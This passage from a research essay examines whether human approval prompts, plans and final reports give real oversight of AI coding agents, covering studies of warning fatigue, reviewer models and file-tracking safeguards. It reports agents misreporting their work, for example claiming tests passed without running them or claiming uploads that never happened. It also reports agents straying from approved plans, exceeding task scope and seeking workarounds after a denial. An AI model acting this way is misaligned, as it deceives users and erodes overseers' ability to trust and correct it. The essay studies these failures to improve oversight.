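In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested twelve versions of a consent request on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Contrary to earlier findings in social psychology, fewer people agreed when the request was polite, or when the button text made clear that the choice was voluntary. Their explanation is that people had grown used to having to accept licence agreements before they could use a program. The more a request looked like a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking.

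Android phones used to list the permissions an app wanted just before the user installed it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In both groups, about 17% looked at the list. Of the people they watched, 42% did not know it existed. Three said they used to look but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that asked for her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many apps asked for it.

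People who read the list often misunderstood it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents knew that it allowed calls, but almost as many thought it let the app charge their credit card. Respondents who said they had looked at permissions when they last installed an app did better than the rest, but still answered only 30% of the questions correctly on average.

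Felt and colleagues thought the careful minority could protect other users by warning them in app reviews. That can work for an app because everyone who installs it sees the same list of permissions. But an agent's request to delete one firm's server appears once, to one person, so no earlier user can have reviewed it.

Browser warnings show that people do sometimes pay attention. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million security warnings during ordinary browsing. Firefox users clicked past only 7.2% of warnings about malicious software, but Chrome users clicked past 70.2% of warnings that a website's certificate, the file it uses to prove its identity, was faulty.

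False alarms may account for part of this difference. Warnings about malicious software were nearly always right, whereas a certificate warning often means only that someone misconfigured a website. Chrome also repeated its certificate warning at every visit, while Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site. Chrome users clicked past the most common certificate error more often than they clicked past expired certificates (81.8% versus 57.4% of the time), and they did so faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of fatigue.

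Extra clicks and offers of explanation did little to help. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, but 84% of users who had made the first two also made the third. When Chrome showed a certificate warning, people clicked its "Help me understand" button 1.6% of the time. Users of Linux and of test versions of the browsers probably had more technical skill than average, but they clicked past several kinds of warning more often than other people did.

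### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour a day over five days while showing them 260 images a day, most of them security warnings. As warnings reappeared, activity fell in brain areas that process images, and people's eyes rested on fewer points of the screen. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. An earlier scanning study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a sharp drop in brain activity after only the second exposure.

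Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week test with 102 students to see whether people would act on a warning, which a brain scan cannot show. The students installed and ranked apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers named four dangerous permissions, such as one to sell the user's browsing data, and told the students not to install any app that asked for one. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions before they started, and the researchers warned them that they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

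At first the students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks they rejected 64%. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example by moving on the screen.

The students knew which permissions were dangerous, so ignorance does not explain the decline. Volume does not explain it either, because they saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average. Dangerous requests were also common, making up more than a third of the total. It seems that people can stop heeding a warning they understand, even when warnings are far less frequent than those from an agent that asks dozens of times in an afternoon. Varying the appearance of prompts would probably help agents' users too, but it only draws attention to the prompt, and the user still has to read the command.

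Another experiment, by Bravo-Lillo and others, more closely resembles supervising an agent. As Vance and colleagues summarize it, people clicked through the same dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its message changed.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

People who approve almost everything may still be reading what they approve. Doctors who prescribe drugs by computer receive alerts about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations, and they override most of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists and other clinicians who checked the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Often the doctor planned to monitor the patient, or the patient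 had already taken the drug without trouble.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight overrides of drug-interaction alerts by each of 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, who might seem the least careful. Of these 496 overrides, 68.2% were appropriate. The others put patients at risk of harm such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter. This can happen even when every earlier override was correct, because dismissing false alarms can train doctors to stop reading alerts.

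The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't show whether users examine them, because careful users would also approve almost everything if almost everything were harmless. Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many users click reflexively, but grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver work, so developers should not treat them as proof that the user wants the agent to go ahead in similar cases.

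### Dangers that seldom appear

Most of an agent's requests are harmless, which makes the harmful ones harder to notice. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images miss a target far more often when it rarely appears. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

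People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players seem to have adjusted to how often each item turned up, which is reasonable when the aim is to score points but works poorly for preventing a rare disaster.

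Part of the cause may be that people's minds wander when nothing happens. Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to help people find rare targets, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only change that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar proposal for agents, which is to plant known errors among an agent's requests. Wolfe and colleagues' result suggests that planted errors might make users more alert but also more likely to refuse harmless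 work.

Like someone searching pictures for a weapon, a person who approves hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one arrives finds it hard to stay alert for something that almost never appears. These percentages do not carry over directly, however, because reading a command is a different task from searching a picture.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Testing whether users read what they approve requires planting a request that a careful reader would refuse. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing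 dangerous ran either way, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and performed equally well regardless of session length.

Anthropic also counted the cases in which the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and the rest of the comparison follows from those counts:

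| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester had checked every command that the model reviewer allowed, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The tester would have added little, because people caught only about 5% of the commands that the reviewer let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the reviewer missed may also have been harder for people to recognize, though the 5% figure rests on six cases.

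Anthropic was testing its own product, which it wanted to make the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, the reviewer probably did not score well just by blocking too much, since auto mode stopped only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's March test.

Fatigue may explain only part of the decline from 17% to 5%. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared, and the people who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been quicker and less careful from the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, only hypothesizes that they review requests less closely as a session goes on. Vance and colleagues followed the same students over three weeks and saw a similar decline, which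 makes the hypothesis more credible.

A more serious limit is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A tester who approved the deletion of every file in a disposable environment may have noticed the command and not cared. Older laboratory studies had the same problem. In one that Akhawe and Felt describe, 57 people saw a warning as they logged into a bank's website, some with their own passwords and others with fake ones. Overall, 53% ignored the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task.

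People guarding their own files would therefore probably refuse more than 13.6% of such commands. But the testers had reasons to be more careful than usual. They knew someone was watching, and every session contained a dangerous command, which is unlikely in ordinary work. The refusal rate for real users is uncertain, but even if it were three times 13.6%, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

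*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. On average, players missed a third of the threats, but they missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases an entire disk. By contrast, Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that were also meant to be plainly dangerous.

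The players knew that the game was testing them on this, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Many also came from a programming forum and had chosen to play. So the game can't show how people behave at work, but it does show that many people can recognize a destructive command when they expect one. This makes it more likely that the testers had stopped looking than that they lacked the knowledge.

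Players expected danger, so 45% of the time they refused even a harmless command that clears out old build files. Seven percent of players, however, approved every command they saw.

Outside experiments, people can also get rid of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files involved actions that users had chosen to approve automatically.

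### Attention is different from foresight

In Anthropic's experiment, the danger was visible in the text of the prompt. Anyone with some technical knowledge who read the command could have refused it without predicting anything about the state of the system. The experiment therefore measures whether people pay attention, and it provides little direct evidence about harm that they could not have foreseen by reading.

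The furniture firm's owner could have carefully read the request to delete the idle server and still approved it, because it did not mention the backup. Careful reading of the request to make a storage folder public would not have revealed which records the agent had moved there two days before. The owner received no prompt for the switch to the old database.

The reviewer's 89% has the same limit, because it shows only that a model can recognize a dangerous command in text that tired people overlook.

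In Wauters's game, players most often missed the danger in a command called "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. The name sounds harmless, and 64.7% of players approved the command. A log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server, but a player who read only the command would not have seen this.

The other command displays a file of personal settings for the command line. Players split almost evenly, with 45.9% approving it. Some programmers keep passwords in that file, so displaying it to an agent exposes them, while others keep nothing sensitive there. The right answer depends on what is on the user's own computer, which even the most careful reader could not learn from the prompt.

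Reading is necessary for foresight but does not guarantee it. Failure to read matters most for the view that approving the act is enough. On O'Neill's account, people consent to an act under a description, and the testers who clicked without reading had at most a description like "whatever the agent does next" in mind. A defender of the view could reply that they had decided to trust the agent and were permitting whatever it proposed. Some users do decide this, but then their authority comes from that earlier decision, and the individual clicks add nothing. The log of approvals would look the same whether the user had examined every act or none.

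The results also weaken the case for using prompts to explain what users don't understand. If someone doesn't know what a database snapshot is, an agent can explain it, but the explanation helps only if they read it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to slow deliberation mid-task. A user who has answered fifty prompts quickly may not read an explanation in the next one carefully.

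### What one prompt is worth

A rough calculation shows when a prompt is worth showing. The share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses, whether that reviewer is a person or a model, is the catch rate. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *c* the catch rate and *L* the loss if the harm happens. The prompt then prevents an average loss of *p* × *c* × *L*. Against this stand the cost of the user's attention, *a*, and the cost of wrong refusals. If the user refuses a share *f* of harmless requests and each such mistake costs *w*, the value of the prompt is:

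*p* × *c* × *L* − *a* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *w*

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs $10,000, the average loss is $10 per action. A prompt prevents $1.70 of that loss at the 17% catch rate from the start of a session, and $0.50 at the 5% rate after 50 prompts.

The costs can be similar in size. If the user spends ten seconds on the prompt and their time is worth $60 an hour, the attention costs about 17 cents. If they wrongly refuse 3% of harmless requests and each refusal wastes $5 of work, that adds 15 cents. After these costs, the prompt is worth $1.38 early in the session and 18 cents later. If the agent has to wait an hour because the user is at lunch, the value could easily be negative.

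Now suppose the agent asks only about actions with a 5% chance of harm. The average loss is $500 per action, and a prompt with a 17% catch rate prevents $85 of it. The costs barely matter at that level. The catch rate might also improve, since people find common targets more easily than rare ones.

If the user cannot recognize the harm, the catch rate *c* is close to zero, and so is the benefit, however likely or large the loss. The prompt about the idle server, for example, would have taken the owner a few seconds to answer and prevented nothing. It could become useful only if it included more information, or if the owner asked someone who could check the disk.

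The formula treats each prompt separately, but each prompt tends to reduce the attention that later ones receive. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which two have a 5% chance of harm and 98 have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and each harmful action costs $10,000. If the agent asks about all 100 and the tired user catches 5% of the harmful ones, the prompts prevent an average loss of $99, with $50 coming from the two risky actions and $49 from the rest. If the agent asks only about the two risky actions and the user catches 17% of the harmful ones, the prompts prevent an average loss of $170 and also take less of the user's time.

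This example assumes that the software can identify the two risky actions and that the user's attention depends only on the number of prompts. Fixed rules or a reviewer model could sort the actions, but they will sometimes make mistakes, and the user will never see a dangerous action that they classify as safe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends a similar division, in which low-risk actions proceed, risky ones need approval, and others are forbidden.

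If a reviewer model is already in place, asking a person to approve every remaining action would add very little. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which would reduce the average loss from $10 to $1.10. The testers refused about 5% of those missed commands, so asking a person as well would prevent about six cents of loss per action, less than the assumed cost of the person's time.

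These calculations make two assumptions that favor prompts. First, they assume that refusing an action prevents the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents try to find another way when a user denies permission, and the alternative may do the same damage. Second, they assume that users give every prompt the same attention, although someone who sees the word "delete" may look harder than someone who sees a script with a familiar name. A better estimate would need separate catch rates for different kinds of harm.

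Using the average loss may also undervalue prompts, because it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $10. A large company can accept that equivalence, but a small firm that would close if it lost its order history has good reason to pay more than the average loss to avoid losing it. Even so, the firm would get more for its money from a protected backup than from a prompt that it has only a 5% chance of using well.

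### Asking, acting or doing nothing

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz worked out a related calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar to schedule a meeting. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. Horvitz compared the expected value of each choice and derived two thresholds for that probability. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act without asking above the upper one.

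Suppose that an action is worth $10 if the user wants it and costs $30 if they do not, and that asking costs $1. Let *q* be the probability that the user wants the action. If the user always answers correctly, the average values are:

- doing nothing: 0
- asking: 10*q* − 1
- acting: 10*q* − 30(1 − *q*)

Asking is better than doing nothing when *q* is above 10%, and better than acting without asking unless *q* is above about 97%. So the program should ask an attentive user in most cases.

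The range shrinks quickly if the user doesn't read the question. If the user approves every action they want but refuses only 17% of those they don't want, asking is the best choice only when *q* is between about 74% and 80%. If they refuse only 5%, asking is never the best choice, because it costs $1 and changes almost no outcomes. The program should then act if it is more than 75% sure that the user wants the action, and otherwise do nothing.

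Horvitz's upper threshold, above which an agent should act without asking, matches the calculation of a prompt's value. Asking is better than acting when the chance that the action is unwanted, multiplied by the catch rate and the loss, exceeds the burden of asking. Horvitz's framework also includes the option of doing nothing, which ag
ents' developers can overlook. A user's inattention is a reason to stop asking, but it does not mean the agent should go ahead. With these numbers, an agent that is 60% sure what a tired user wants should do nothing.

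Horvitz also advised designers to consider the user's attention in timing offers of help. An agent could follow this advice by saving up non-urgent questions until the user returns from other work. This would not have helped with the failed database move, which needed an answer that night.

LookOut's questions were about what the user wanted, which the user knew. Many of the questions agents ask are different because the user may not know the answer. When an agent asks whether it may delete a named server, the user may share its goal of lowering the bill and still have no idea whether deletion is safe.

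## Do plans and reports tell users what the agent does?

An agent that shows its plan before it starts asks fewer questions than one that asks about every step, and users may be better able to answer the questions it does ask. The owner of the furniture firm cannot judge a deletion command, but she may well see that the week before a sale is a bad time to move the order database.

Users also seem to scrutinize plans more often than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and it interprets the gap this way. That is probably right, because people who approved plans out of habit would not reject so many.

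But users may reject a plan without having caught anything harmful, because they prefer a different design or because reading it made them realize what they wanted. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since the work has not started, whereas refusing a permission request interrupts a job in progress. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among ordinary prompts but reports no similar test with plans, so the 39% is compatible with users stopping nearly every dangerous plan or hardly any.

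Plans may contain little that would reveal a danger. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects and found that they most often cover the implementation steps, the files involved and how to test the result. A reader can learn from these what the agent intends to do and where, but not necessarily what it will do if a step fails.

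Interviews suggest that developers mostly use plans to settle the design. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how 17 experienced developers worked with agents in mid-2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers drafted plans with the agent, asked it why it proposed two classes instead of one, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code into the plan themselves. One had learned not to leave an agent alone because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Design concerns like these are good reasons to reject a plan, but they have little to do with preventing harm.

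After the work was done, several of the developers also treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and judged the result partly by how good the plan looked. One read the plan and checked the outcome, but said, "I don't care what it does in between." Few watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a volume of work that nobody could fully review, but relying on the plan in this way is safe only if agents do what their plans say.

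### How closely agents follow their plans

Approving a plan usually starts the agent's work without limiting the agent to that plan. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a design in which the part of the system that writes the plan cannot change files. Once the user approves the plan, the main agent gets every tool, including those that edit files and run commands, whether or not the plan calls for them. If a test fails or the scope of the task changes, the main agent can request a new plan.

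*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard instructions set out four phases: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it, and check the fix. Nothing enforced this plan, and the four models treated it differently. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added work of its own. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

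Agents that followed the plan tended to fix more bugs, and reminding them of it every five steps reduced violations. A poor plan was worse than no plan. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by 13% on average. The plans were general instructions given to fairly small or old models, so current agents may more closely follow a plan written for one task and approved by a user.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. For each session, it compared what the agent said it would do, the software's log of its tool calls, and the agent's final report. It sorted the contents of each record into six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing commands.

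To measure how far an agent departed from its plan, they calculated a divergence score:

divergence = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) ÷ (number of planned steps)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of actions that appears in both the plan and the log in the same order, even if other actions come in between. Suppose the furniture firm's agent plans to move the order database to a smaller machine, and the records look like this:

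| | Plan | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the list of machines (read) | Read the list of machines (read) |
| 2 | Save a copy of the database settings (write) | Run the command that changes the machine (execute) |
| 3 | Run the command that changes the machine (execute) | Read the error log (read) |
| 4 | Fetch the new price from the supplier's website (network) | Save a copy of the database settings (write) |

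The longest series of actions that the two columns share has two steps, such as reading and then executing, so divergence is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The agent dropped only one of its four steps, fetching the price. The rest of the divergence comes from saving the settings too late, when the copy may no longer contain what the firm would need to restore the earlier settings.

The score counts types of action and does not measure what the actions affect. If the agent had changed the wrong machine, the log would still have matched the plan, because both entries would be "execute". The score can therefore be low even when the agent departs from the plan in the way the owner would care about most, and a harmless change of order can raise it.

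In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan and a log, average divergence was 0.36, and agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. The true share of dropped steps may be somewhat lower, because steps the agent never promised can be counted as dropped. A language model extracted the steps from the agents' prose, and a check by hand found that 33 of 171 extracted steps were not in the text. Many of the plans were also remarks made during the work, such as what the agent would do next, rather than plans a user had formally approved.

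Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that about 87% of the agents' actions appeared in no stated plan. They warn against reading this as constant improvisation, because plans are much shorter than logs. The median plan had six steps and the median log 59 actions. If an agent carried out each of six planned steps with a single action and took 53 other actions along the way, 90% of its actions would be unplanned even though it had done everything it promised.

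Developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code later when the agent had departed far from its plan. This supports the idea that many departures are sensible, at least as far as the code is concerned. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. If an agent had deleted a backup or sent a file to the wrong person, a developer might have had no reason to edit the code.

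### What the final report leaves out

Users who do not watch the agent work usually rely on the report it writes at the end. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, reports referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. Reports have to omit some actions, because a complete one would be as long as the log. But when another model tried to reconstruct the types and number of actions from the report alone, it scored only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

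When an agent followed its plan, its report typically matched the log at least as well as it matched the plan. As agents diverged further from their plans, the sequence of actions in their reports came to resemble the plan more than the log. But only 38.7% of reports overall resembled the plan more closely, and the measure is coarse because the median report contained four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not infer that the agents meant to mislead anyone, or that the reports were wrong about outcomes.

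The pattern is still a problem for a developer who approves a plan and later reads the report. If both describe the same steps, the report seems to confirm that the agent did what the developer approved, but the two may match most closely when the agent did something else.

Some reports were plainly unsupported. In one, the agent said that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it said that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. Users most need to check claims about outcomes like these, and a plan that includes "run the tests" makes them easy to believe.

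Developers do catch some false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.6% of these episodes the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by declaring success too early, and in 10.2% it had gone beyond the scope of the task. These episodes became less common over time, but false reports made up a growing share of them. The count leaves out any false report that the developer believed. The study also draws partly on the same collection of sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the two studies are not fully independent.

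### Reasonable steps and wrong results

A fuller account of the agent's work can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI or reviewed its work. This agent operates a web browser and lets users edit its plan before it starts.

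In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it instead. Only half of the participants who encountered this estimate noticed it. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. A sensible plan to look up the prices and compare the totals would not have revealed either problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observe that many such assumptions arise at points nobody can predict during planning.

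Their second study compared ways of summarizing finished work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested the designs on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. A plan can lead users to make the same mistake, because it describes the process but not how well the agent will carry out each step.

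For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the ordinary display, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. Those who found an error took 230 seconds instead of 271. Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and it rose most, from 3.6 to 4.8, among people who had accepted a wrong answer. The display's green check marks may have contributed to this. They were based on the agent's own account, so participants saw a check mark beside a requirement even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

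The study had only 12 participants, so it may have missed a real gain in accuracy. It also tested review after the work was finished, when a user can reject an answer but may not be able to reverse an action. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants watching an agent live described switching between its written plan and a view of its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

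*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an older experiment, more directly compared approving plans with approving steps. In it, 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. The way people handled flawed plans is more likely to still apply.

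The agent produced correct results 54% of the time without user involvement, 53% when users reviewed only the actions, 47% when they reviewed only the plan, and 56% when they reviewed both. None of these overall differences was statistically significant, so the experiment provides no evidence that reviewing a plan works better than reviewing actions.

Three of the six plans were flawed. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result. Being able to edit the plans did not make people's trust more accurate. In every group, people judged about half of the plans correctly, as they would have by trusting all six.

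In one task, the user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. A tutorial had explained this restriction, yet only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the right result. The plan mentioned everything the user had asked for, so people could see the fault only if they thought about how the software would carry out the plan.

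Editing also spoiled some good plans. When people could change a sound plan for setting alarms, fewer of them ended up with the right alarms. Reviewing the agent's actions clearly helped in one task, a trip to Japan, where it raised correct results from 6% to 23%. The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving the plan could not have prevented this because the plan left the choice of itinerary open.

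### When a departure needs fresh approval

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources for action but do not control it. In her account, people use a plan to prepare, respond to what they find, and afterwards describe what they did as if they had followed the plan. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied that plans do control action and that deviations from them are exceptions.

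Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think agents behave much as Suchman described, because they often depart from their plans and then write reports that make their actions sound closer to the plan than they were. A plan used as a resource still influences what an agent does. Liu and colleagues found that removing a phase from the plan made agents less successful, even when they usually skipped that phase.

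If plans work this way, it is unclear what a user authorizes by approving one. If the approval covers only the steps as written, an agent that reads an error log the plan did not mention is acting without authority, and so is almost every agent that does useful work. If the approval covers anything that serves the goal, it adds nothing to the original request. The furniture firm's owner, for example, had already told the agent to cut the bill.

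A better answer, which fits Dougherty's principle, depends on what the user had reason to rely on in the plan. If the agent planned to get prices from the supplier's website but takes them from last month's invoice, the owner has no reason to object. If the agent finds that one of five servers marked for deletion is in use and leaves it alone, it has done less than the owner allowed, so it needs no new permission. It should still report the change because the saving will be smaller.

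Steps that an agent skips can matter more than steps it adds. An owner might approve a plan to delete several servers because the agent will first copy each server's disk. If one copy fails and the agent deletes that server anyway, every action it took was in the plan. But the owner never agreed to deletion without a copy, so the agent had no authority to delete that server. Software that checks only for unplanned actions would miss this.

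An agent should therefore get fresh approval before departing from the plan in a way that removes a safeguard the plan promised, gives up something the user wanted to keep, or extends to data, people or spending the plan did not include. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends showing the plan before work starts and asking again when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. Even a sensible departure can need fresh approval. For example, switching to the previous morning's copy of the order database may have been sensible, but it gave up a day's orders.

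An agent that asked about every departure from its plan would bring back the constant prompts that people learn to ignore. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that more human involvement is not enough by itself, and that supervision has to help people recognize important decisions in time to intervene.

Software cannot yet reliably pick out the decisions that a user ought to verify, including those that might be reasonable. For example, leaving incomplete records out of an analysis may be sound practice, but it changes which people the results describe. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 real programming sessions. None scored above 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision that the user later objected to.

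Some departures from a plan are easier to detect. If the plan states that a copy must come before a deletion, ordinary code can block the deletion until the copy exists. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing users which planned steps match an action in the log and which logged actions were not in the plan. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to see clearly what had changed from the previous plan, and some wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or refusing.

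The agent that failed to make the promised copy of the server could tell the owner so and ask whether to delete the server anyway or keep it for another month at a stated price. The owner can choose to keep the server without knowing what is on the disk.

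## Can an approval screen show the consequences?

The owner can make that choice because the agent reports that it has no copy of the disk. A better screen could also have helped with the furniture firm's lost backup and exposed customer records, but only if software could have found the missing facts and the owner had acted on them.

### Commands without their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval prompt that did not make clear what the command would do. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, but the prompt did not show the one-word change. A short command can reveal even less, since someone who approves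 "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever code that script contains.

Uninformative prompts contributed to about a tenth of the reports, far fewer than the 130 in which the model chose a wrong action. But public reports leave out most harm that nobody noticed, which is the kind a prompt that shows only a command is most likely to hide. Users cannot count on the agent to point out this harm either. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

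The researchers propose having the filesystem, the part of the computer that stores files, report what happens to them. It can detect a deletion regardless of which command caused it. Their filesystem, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, so the user reviews a list of changed and deleted files instead of a series of commands. The agent sees a similar list after each command and can go back to an earlier state. Nobody can undo a program's access to a secret once the program has read it, so YoloFS also asks the user for permission before a program opens a protected file, and the request names the file.

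The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged a small project. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, but saw the changes and accepted them in the other three. In one of these, a script copied a project's source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be a normal part of deployment. YoloFS still held the deletion so that the user could reject it, but no people took part in the test, so it is unclear how many would have rejected it. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut the average number of user interactions from 0.9 to 0.4 with about the same success rate.

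A complete list of effects can leave out why an effect matters. Suppose the furniture firm's owner had read "This deletes the server and its disk, which holds 200 GB of files." The message would have been accurate, and the owner might still have approved the deletion, because it omitted the important fact that the firm had no other backup. Someone had to look at everything else the firm owned to establish that.

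### Tracing data from file to file

Cumulative effects are harder to display because no single command causes them. In the invoice attack that Hossain and colleagues describe, a reviewer has to remember that the user allowed only summary totals, notice that raw rows were copied into a report file several steps later, and connect both facts to the final request to send that file to the auditor.

Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps its own record of what the agent's tools do and never relies on the agent's account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the ledger records the file's ancestry, meaning the data it came from. If the agent makes a new file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *zₖ*, and *L* stands for ancestry, then:

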